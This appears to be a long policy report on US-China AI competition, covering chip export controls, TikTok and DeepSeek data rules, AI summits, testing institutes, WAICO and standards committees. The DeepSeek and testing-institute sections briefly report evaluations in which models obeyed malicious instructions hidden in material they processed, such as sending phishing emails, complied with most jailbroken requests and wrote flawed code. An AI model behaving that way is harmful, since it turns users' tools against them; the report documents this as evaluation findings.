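On paper, a 910C has about four-fifths of an H200's processing performance, so 600,000 of them would equal about 480,000 H200s. If the report about Hong Kong is accurate, Beijing was keeping out more computing power than Huawei planned to add in a year with its best chip. This comparison leaves out other Chinese chips and uses Huawei's planned output, but it suggests that China's shortage of computing power by late 2026 was partly by choice.

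The controls have had less effect on China's models, the best of which remain only months behind their US counterparts. Distillation may be one reason the gap is small. Ahmed partly blamed the controls for China's weaker autumn, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the other causes.

### Whether the controls buy safety

Under the game-theory model, chip controls that lengthen the American lead should give American companies more time for testing. The controls also reduce the number of places where anyone can train a frontier model, so governments have fewer developers to watch. BIS justifies the controls on security grounds, warning that advanced AI could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks.

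There is little evidence, however, that anyone has used the extra time to work on safety. The administration describes the American lead as a route to dominance, and companies have kept releasing models every few months. The lead could still help in an emergency, for example if a test revealed a danger that took six months to fix.

The controls may also increase enmity, which would reduce the benefit of a larger lead. In the model, the leader can keep a safety level of at most Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. If controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the maximum safety level stays at 0.4. Real enmity can't be measured on such a scale, but Chinese officials often cite the chip rules as proof that Washington wants to hold their country back.

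Critics of the controls also argue that they speed up China's move towards independence in chips. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and was already subsidising it heavily, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips that they would otherwise have considered too slow. The reversals on the H20 strengthened that reason, since no company wants to depend on a supply that Washington might cut off, restore and then tax within five months. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 is consistent with its having drawn this lesson, although it also protects Huawei from a better product.

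Supporters of the export controls can reply that selling freely would have given China far more computing power when its own chips were worst. This seems right for 2022 to 2025. The argument is weaker now that Washington offers H200s and Beijing rejects most of them.

China's independence from American chips would also make any future agreement between the two governments to limit the largest training runs harder to verify. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Bills in the US Senate would have Commerce track exported AI chips to prevent diversion, and the same records could help verify a limit, but they would cover only chips subject to American law. Inspectors would depend on what China chose to show them about any Huawei chips that replaced Nvidia ones.

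## TikTok, DeepSeek and the rules on where data may go

The United States and China also restrict each other's access to data. Data-protection laws mostly began as protection for people against companies and their own governments. Over the past decade, both governments have added rules meant to keep information about their citizens and infrastructure away from foreign states.

The United States and China can each point to real spying by the other. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was obtaining users' data from American internet companies, and Chinese officials have cited this ever since. *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, lists hacks that American officials attribute to China. Chinese hackers took "reams" of personal data from the US government's personnel office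 and stole financial data on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency. They "almost certainly" took health data on nearly 80 million people from an insurer.

None of these thefts needed a Chinese app. But American officials concluded that China was assembling large data sets on Americans, and that it could also buy such data or get it through Chinese companies. On this view, a company's nationality matters more than its privacy policy. The officials also worried that China would use the data to improve its AI.

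### China's data laws

China's Data Security Law took effect in September 2021. It covers almost all data handled in China, personal or not, and data handled abroad if the handling harms China's security. Officials classify data by the damage a leak could do. "Core data" bear on national security and the foundations of the economy. "Important data" are a wider class that ministries and local governments define for each industry. For the car industry, they include data on traffic around military sites and on the operation of charging networks. A company that handles important data must name a person responsible for them and report regularly on the risks.

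Sending data abroad may require a review by the Cyberspace Administration. The government relaxed the rules in March 2024. Most companies now need a review only for important data, for ordinary personal data on more than 1 million people, or for sensitive personal data on more than 10,000 people, counted from 1 January each year. Smaller transfers may need a standard contract or a certificate, and many routine ones, such as hotel bookings, need neither. The law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese government's approval.

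The Munich Security Conference's worry about TikTok rests on an article of Chinese law that obliges companies to cooperate when the police or state security need data for an investigation or for national security. Officials must first go through "strict" approval procedures. The D.C. Circuit relied on two older laws, from 2015 and 2017. It described the 2017 law as giving the state "full access" to companies' data, though the law's text is narrower and requires "technical support and assistance". The difference may not matter much in practice, because a Chinese company has no independent court in which to resist a demand from state security.

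### The American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Since 2024 it has instead adopted three rules against transferring data to particular countries. These rules work very differently from the Chinese review.

| Rule | Data | Recipients | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese export review | Important data; personal data above the thresholds | Anyone outside mainland China | Pass a government review first |
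| US law on TikTok, April 2024 | No particular data; it covers apps | ByteDance, and other large apps under Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean control that the president designates | App stores and hosting companies must drop the app unless its owner sells it |
| US data-broker law, in force since June 2024 | Sensitive personal data in any amount | The same four countries and companies they control | Data brokers must not sell or transfer the data |
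| US Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025 | Six kinds of sensitive personal data in bulk; some data about government staff and sites in any amount | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and people and companies tied to them | Avoid some transactions altogether; add security measures to others |

Under the Justice Department rule, "bulk" means data on more than 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and 10,000 for health or financial records. The threshold is more than 1,000 devices for precise location, and more than 100,000 people for ordinary identifiers, such as a name linked to a device number. Companies must add up their transfers over 12 months. The rule applies even to anonymous or encrypted data, which makes sense if a rival can store the data until it can read them.

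Suppose a company has clinics in Boston and Shanghai, each with the health records of 12,000 patients. Sending the Shanghai records to Boston, Paris or Singapore requires a Chinese government review. The Justice Department rule lets the company send the Boston records to a French laboratory without permission, but forbids selling them to a Chinese buyer. The company may hire a Chinese firm to process the Boston records if it prevents the firm from reading them in identifiable form.

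With 9,000 patients in each city, the Shanghai clinic would normally need only a standard contract or a certificate, and the American rule wouldn't apply. Both countries set the threshold for health records at 10,000 people, though they count over slightly different periods. The main difference is that China reviews transfers to any foreign country, while the American rule covers only transfers to listed adversaries.

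### The case against TikTok

TikTok shows short videos that an algorithm picks for each user. By 2024 it had about 170 million monthly users in the United States. Its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, relaunched it there in 2018 after buying a rival app, Musical.ly, and American officials began to worry that year. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business and separately used emergency powers to prohibit transactions with the company. His claim that TikTok threatened national security was a securitising move, meant to justify the prohibition as an exceptional measure, but two courts blocked the prohibition because it went beyond his emergency powers.

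President Biden withdrew the ban in 2021 and negotiated instead. In its final offer, in August 2022, TikTok proposed a separate American unit whose key managers the US government would approve. The American software company Oracle would store the data and inspect the source code, and the government could shut the app down in certain circumstances. TikTok divided the data into three classes. It would keep "protected" data, such as passwords and personal details, from ByteDance except under special procedures. ByteDance could receive "public" data, such as posted videos, and "excepted" data, such as encrypted phone numbers needed to route traffic.

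The Biden administration rejected the offer because some data would still reach China and ByteDance would still have control. It also doubted that it could check whether ByteDance kept its promises. Congress then passed the 2024 law, which gave ByteDance 270 days to sell. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on 17 January 2025, citing TikTok's scale, its "susceptibility to foreign adversary control" and the amount of sensitive data it collected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025).

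The public evidence was strong on some points and weak on others. TikTok's privacy policy showed that it collected a great deal of data, including browsing history, typing patterns and perhaps faceprints and voiceprints. Good evidence also shows that employees in China could see data about Americans. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had looked up journalists' data, including their internet addresses, while trying to find the source of leaks. Former employees said that the company running the American app had approved sending US data to China several times.

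There was much less evidence that the Chinese state had obtained any of this data. A congressional committee cited public reports that Chinese agents had inspected TikTok's internal platform, but the D.C. Circuit said its decision didn't depend on such reports. In a 2023 lawsuit, a former ByteDance executive alleged that Communist Party officials had used the company's data to follow protesters in Hong Kong in 2018. ByteDance denied this. The US government did show that the Party had the means to put pressure on ByteDance, which had an internal Party committee of at least 138 employees, including senior managers.

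On propaganda, the government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that Beijing had forced TikTok to manipulate content in the United States. But it said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content in other countries at Beijing's demand. The judges found it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied having done this. The government also gave the Supreme Court classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see, but the justices didn't consider it.

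The public evidence showed that Beijing could probably use TikTok against Americans, but not that it had done so. The D.C. Circuit thought this was enough because the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize". This standard is a reasonable way to guard against spies, who try not to leave evidence. But it gives a company from a distrusted country no way to clear itself, because good behaviour so far can't rule out what its government might demand later. It also can't serve as a common rule, since each country would treat the other's companies as dangerous owners.

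### TikTok's new owners

TikTok went offline in the United States for a few hours in January 2025. Trump, then about to return to office, promised not to enforce the law for the time being. Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* reports that the app returned to both companies' stores on 13 February. In a letter to Apple, the Department of Justice gave up any claims the government might have had against the company under the law. Although Congress had called the measure urgent, the administration did not enforce it for a year while it looked for buyers for the app.

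In January 2026 investors set up a joint venture to run TikTok's American app. The founding announcement from the American investment firm Silver Lake, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists three main owners with 15% each: Silver Lake, Oracle, and MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates. ByteDance has 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as controlled by a foreign adversary. Eight other investors share the remaining 35.1%. Under the plan described by Caixin Global (2025), existing ByteDance shareholders would receive 30.1%. If the investors kept to that plan, ByteDance and its shareholders together own half of the venture, although many of those shareholders are American.

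The arrangement resembles the offer that the Biden administration turned down:

| | TikTok's offer, 2022 | Joint venture, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's stake in the American unit | 100% | 19.9% |
| American users' data | In Oracle's cloud; some classes could go to ByteDance | In Oracle's cloud; ByteDance staff have no direct access |
| Algorithm | ByteDance develops it; Oracle inspects it | ByteDance owns it; the venture retrains it on American data |
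| Advertising and online shopping | Under ByteDance's ownership | TikTok's global business runs them |
| Oversight | US government approves key managers and can order a shutdown in some cases | Majority-American board, outside auditors and Oracle |

The algorithm is the hardest part of the TikTok deal to reconcile with the 2024 law. Under that law, a sale counts only if the president determines that it rules out any "operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. Yet Gordon (2026) reports in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and that the venture may pay it a fee of up to half the American profits. Chinese law probably influenced this outcome. Exporters of this kind of recommendation technology have needed a licence from Beijing since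 2020, so Beijing could have blocked an outright sale.

The administration then had to decide whether federal employees could use the app again. A separate 2022 law bans TikTok from government devices, along with successor apps from ByteDance or "an entity owned by" ByteDance. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that ByteDance "owns" an entity only if it has a controlling stake. The opinion notes that nobody says an investor owns Meta just because they hold some of its shares. It concedes that Congress included an exception for a sale in the 2024 law but not in the 2022 one, which could suggest that Congress wanted a stricter rule for government devices.

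The Office of Legal Counsel's account of the new safeguards comes from a letter by the joint venture's general counsel. In 2022 the government had refused to rely on TikTok's promises. The Office would presumably answer that an American-controlled board now makes those promises, which is a real change. But its opinion contains no independent test of whether data still reach ByteDance. On 10 August the White House budget director told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) that employees could use TikTok on government devices.

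Critics with very different sympathies found the change hard to explain on security grounds. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) said the supposed dangers "magically melted away" after Trump took office. Experts cited in China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) said the reversal showed that the restrictions had largely been about ownership and geopolitics. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) saw "very little benefit for very high risk" in putting the app on official phones, according to EPIC's *TikTok can be on government phones. Managing it comes next* (2026).

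China Daily's point is less damaging than it sounds, because the stated concern was always ownership. The administration's case is weaker on the algorithm, because ByteDance kept it even though it had been one of the two reasons for forcing a sale.

### DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its free chatbot was the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States. People tell a chatbot things they wouldn't post on TikTok, such as symptoms or a draft contract. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored this information on servers in China.

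Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected, where it stored it and on what legal basis. The two Chinese companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called the answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data.

DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February after acknowledging that it had neglected Korean law. In April the country's Personal Information Protection Commission reported that the app had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of users' questions, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's interface, and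 that it had stopped sending the questions on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred text deleted and to publish a privacy policy in Korean. DeepSeek agreed to make changes, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

Both authorities found breaches of ordinary privacy law, but neither reported that the Chinese state had read anyone's chats. In South Korea, DeepSeek fixed enough of the breaches to return. Some of the danger came from carelessness. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with chat histories among more than a million lines of records.

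In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance system. The official published no evidence. Researchers at the security company Feroot found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send data to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company barred from operating in the United States. They did not see the code send any data to the company during tests in North America.

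Several governments restricted DeepSeek on their own devices without waiting for proof of harm. Taiwan barred its agencies from using it at the end of January 2025, and Australia followed on 4 February. Several South Korean ministries blocked it that week. In the United States, the Navy, NASA and states including Texas and New York restricted it in early 2025, and the Czech government banned it from public administration in July. These precautions caused little disruption because officials could easily use another chatbot.

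### DeepSeek's model without its app

DeepSeek also publishes its models' trained parameters, so a hospital can run R1 on its own computers. The model cannot send patients' records to China if those computers are disconnected from the internet. American companies can also offer R1 from American servers, as Microsoft began to do within days of its release. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

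The remaining risks come from how the model behaves. CAISI examined them in September 2025 by running DeepSeek's published models on its own servers. It found three main problems:

- Agents using the R1-0528 model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. For example, they might send out phishing emails while sorting someone's inbox.
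- With a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Anyone with enough computing power who doubts CAISI's neutrality can repeat its tests on the models. Users can also alter the models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

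The security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write software and found serious flaws in 19% of the results. When the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Party line. Flaws like these are harder to notice, and a company that runs the model on its own computers is still exposed to them, so it needs to check the code.

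As with the facial recognition camera, American and Chinese experts could agree more easily on a standard for the product than on one for its maker. They could jointly measure how often a downloaded model fails a test, but they are unlikely to agree on what Chinese officials might demand from the company behind an app.

### Chinese restrictions on foreign technology

China has acted on similar suspicions. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, saying a review had found serious security risks, which it didn't describe. The decision looked like retaliation because it came seven months after Washington's first big round of AI chip controls, though the regulator presented it as an ordinary security matter. Its questions in 2025 about possible back doors in Nvidia's H20 chip followed the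 same pattern.

China places similar limits on foreign software. A confidential 2022 order, known as Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign office and business software by 2027, according to The Wall Street Journal. Government purchasing rules from late 2023 discourage agencies from buying Intel and AMD processors and Microsoft's Windows. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, for fear that it would send confidential information abroad.

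The Chinese government has also kept data collected by Chinese companies inside the country. In July 2021, days after the Chinese taxi app Didi sold shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review of Didi and removed it from app stores. A year later it fined Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. In 2023 China's largest database of academic papers cut off many foreign universities from part of its collection, citing the rules on data exports.

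China has generally published less evidence for its measures than the United States did for the TikTok law. Micron had no public court case like TikTok's, in which the US government had to admit what it didn't know.

### Proposals for shared rules

China proposed a common standard, the Global Data Security Initiative, in September 2020, a month after the US State Department announced a "Clean Network" programme to exclude Chinese telecoms equipment, apps and cloud services. States would promise not to make their companies store foreign data at home, and not to take data located in another country without that country's permission. Companies would not build back doors into their products. The Arab League and five Central Asian countries later signed joint statements along these lines.

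If China kept those promises, it would resolve much of the American complaint about TikTok's data. But the initiative has no inspections or penalties, so each government would judge its own conduct. China also left in place its laws requiring companies to help state security, with no exception for data about foreigners. The United States had just refused a more detailed offer from TikTok because it couldn't monitor compliance, so it could hardly accept the initiative as a substitute for the TikTok law.

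China's Global Cross-border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative, from November 2024, focuses more on trade. It encourages countries to let ordinary business data move freely and opposes using overly broad definitions of national security to block it. It also allows states to restrict data for genuine security reasons. Since every government considers its own reasons genuine, the text would not clearly rule out either the Justice Department rule or China's export reviews.

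The United States had long wanted binding rules to let data flow freely across borders. It put them into its trade agreements with Japan, Mexico and Canada and promoted them in talks among about 90 members of the World Trade Organization. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support in the talks for these rules, for limits on requirements to store data locally, and for protection of companies' source code. The US trade representative, Katherine Tai, wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. Critics said the withdrawal would help China, which had been reluctant to accept free data flows.

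In July 2024 most of the participants, including China and the EU, backed a text that covered subjects such as electronic signatures and spam but left out free data flows. The United States did not endorse even this weaker agreement, partly because it wanted a stronger exception for national security. Its security concerns were not only about China. Domestic politics explains why it had given up its own proposal in 2023.

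### The comparison with the European Union

Privacy law can restrict data transfers even between countries that are not rivals. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may send personal data abroad only if the data keep essentially the same protection there. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance. In May 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States.

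The same regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mostly because the company hadn't shown that data its staff could open in China were safe from Chinese surveillance laws. During the inquiry, TikTok said it did not store European users' data in China, but it later discovered that it had stored some there and told the regulator in April 2025. Meta's fine was more than twice as large. Both cases relied on the same European rules on data transfers, and neither depended on calling a country an adversary.

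*The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* treats regulation as securitised if it puts security ahead of aims such as individual rights. By that standard, the EU's rules on data transfers are not securitised, but some of its other measures are, such as the European Commission's February 2023 ban on TikTok on its staff's work phones.

The rivalry seems to explain most of the American restrictions on data, part of the Chinese ones and little of the European ones. The TikTok law and the Justice Department rule are hard to imagine without it, because both name adversaries. Without the rivalry, the EU would probably have much the same transfer rules, and China would still want control over data, for domestic order as well as foreign policy. On regulation at home, The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) notes that China has rules on training data and on labelling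 AI-generated content, while Trump has dismissed calls for new federal AI rules.

The EU and the United States eventually agreed on terms for data transfers. In 2022 President Biden limited what American intelligence agencies may do with Europeans' data and created a special court to hear complaints. The European Commission approved transfers again in 2023, and an EU court upheld its decision in September 2025. A similar agreement between Washington and Beijing would require China to let foreigners challenge its state security ministry, and neither of China's proposals contains anything like that.

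## AI summits, testing institutes and technical standards

Governments can agree on how to test an AI model without opening their databases to each other. Since 2023 they have held four AI summits, each of which produced a text that was not legally binding. The United States and China both signed the first and latest texts, but each signed only one of the two in between.

| Summit | Backers of the text | United States | China |
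|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Didn't sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | Signed | Signed |

### What the summits committed states to

The Bletchley signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. This led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China nominated an adviser for the report. The United States supported the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second a year later, according to Time magazine.

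On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The group included the United States but not China, although both had signed the joint declaration the day before.

The Seoul statement was the most specific of the four. Ministers promised to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, such as when it gave real help to someone making a biological weapon. China attended the ministers' meeting but didn't sign. Governments were supposed to take up the thresholds at the Paris summit, but it didn't produce any.

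Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), also made a promise in Seoul. They said they would publish the level of risk they considered intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model that exceeded it. MiniMax and 01.AI, also Chinese, joined later. In 2025 METR, an American research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. Some American companies were also late. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before it published a safety document for the model, and said the release was experimental.

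In Paris, the French hosts widened the subject to jobs, energy and poorer countries' access to AI. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. The British government found it vague on global governance and weak on national security. Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and told other countries not to form technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. Rivalry with China was part of the American position, but it doesn't explain the British one.

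The New Delhi declaration is even less demanding. It encourages countries to share tools and widen access to AI, and participation is voluntary. The Trump administration signed it, although Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

### What a testing institute does

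Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. Such an institute is a government laboratory that examines models, usually by agreement with the developer. A test before release goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the institute access to a nearly finished model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off so that testers can see what it is able to do.
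2. Testers give it questions on subjects such as virology, and practical tasks such as breaking into a computer on an isolated network. They often add software tools, because a model without them may look weaker than it is.
3. They compare the results with those of older models and, where possible, of human experts.
4. Other testers try to get around the safeguards.
5. The institute reports its findings to the developer, who decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it anyway.

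In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model. It completed 18 of 40 hacking exercises (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best of the older models, a difference that could easily be chance. A month earlier they had tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American testers got around its safeguards in most cases with publicly known tricks. The institutes published these results after Anthropic had already released the model.

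A common standard for such tests would need agreement on the tasks, the tools and the score that counts as dangerous. Even friendly institutes find this difficult. When several of them ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, small differences in procedure changed the results.

### From safety institute to standards centre

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the standards agency NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre still makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But Lutnick also told it to examine foreign models for back doors, resist foreign rules that burden American companies, and work with NIST to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

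The technical work largely survived. The change matters more for cooperation with China, because the office that could compare test methods with a Chinese laboratory now has orders to defeat Chinese influence over those methods.

The international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members. It still exists, but in December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

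China is not a member of the network. Its nearest equivalent to the members' institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts presented at the time of the Paris summit. The association links existing organisations such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and represents them abroad. It is not an exact counterpart, because it isn't a government laboratory with early access to models.

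### The United Nations

The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution was binding or covered military uses, so each government could support the other's without giving up much.

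In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. The panel's 40 experts summarise research and serve in a personal capacity. Two are American and two are Chinese. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

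At the first dialogue, in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Pressure for stronger international oversight of AI grew in September. About twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body, but the United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted the leading AI countries to share information about new dangers within a multilateral framework for managing risk. OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei went to the UN that week to ask for oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump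 calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own body. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon followed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37:

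| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
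| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that there were 38 founding members by then and that China was the first to approve. The organisation was not yet fully operating.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members have nearly half of the world's people. Ordinary population figures give about 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. The membership also overlaps with that of the older Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc led by China and Russia. All nine countries whose leaders issued the AI declaration published in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* are WAICO members. India belongs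 to the bloc but is not listed in the declaration or among WAICO's members.

Still, several of these countries have ties to both sides. Kenya is in both WAICO and the network of testing institutes. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia belong to WAICO and buy American chips, though the American rule of November 2026 restricts shipments to all three. That month Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited "more Mekong countries" to join WAICO, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Thailand, whose foreign minister was chairing the meeting with Wang, was the only Mekong country missing from SESEC's list.

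It's less clear what WAICO will do. It will have a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out, and it says any state may join. Its priorities are training, matching AI suppliers with customers, and supporting the UN's work. President Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). None of this is a safety standard, but officials who learn AI on Chinese systems may later write their own rules around them. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt China-led standards in practice.

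The new body is outside the UN, which seems odd for a government that wants AI rules to be made mainly through the UN. But in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres calls it a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, and says a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI. China gains either way, because it can support UN bodies in which it has many friends and keep a smaller one at home.

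### The American objection

The Trump administration's case against these efforts is mostly about authority. At the UN on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he wouldn't stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Days later, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Kratsios then set a limit on them, saying that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Washington had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

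Trump repeated the point on 19 November at the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen, China, where he said that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as adding, "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI".

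Reports of that sentence differ on whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist", which would repeat his objection from September and leave room for rules at home. "Robust" would mean he opposed strong rules of any kind, including American ones. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) also has "robust" and takes it from the White House press pool, so that version is better supported, but the pool could have misheard him.

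At the same meeting, Xi called for wider use of AI and better flows of data across borders, and offered $20 million for APEC cooperation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning about regulation with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China "is not opposed" to international oversight inside the UN. That is a weaker position than asking for inspectors.

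A general distrust of international bodies explains the American vote against a panel of scientists better than relative gains do, because the panel can't restrict anyone. Relative gains could still explain some of the American position, since a limit on the most advanced models would hold back the leader more than its rival, and a forum where every country has one vote would probably favour China.

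The administration doesn't object to all international texts on AI. In June 2026 it presented its own Declaration on AI Opportunity to partner countries. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who wanted governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in May that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) convincingly interprets this as an attempt to set global norms.

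### How engineers write a standard together

American and Chinese experts have continued to write AI standards together in technical committees. The main one is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which two private standards organisations in Geneva, ISO and IEC, set up in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and its first chairman, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei at the time.

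Each country has one national member and one vote. A standard usually takes about three years:

1. A national member proposes a subject. Two-thirds of the committee's voting members must agree, and several countries must promise experts.
2. The experts write a draft in a working group. Many of them are employees of companies that will later have to use the standard.
3. National members comment, and the group revises the draft until it has consensus. ISO defines this as the absence of "sustained opposition" on substantial issues, so it doesn't require everyone to agree.
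4. National members vote on the finished draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against.

If 40 committee members vote, 11 votes against will block a standard, so the United States or China would need ten allies to stop one. Both countries therefore have reason to persuade engineers from places like Japan and Germany, which is easier with a technical argument than with a complaint about the other side. A finished standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

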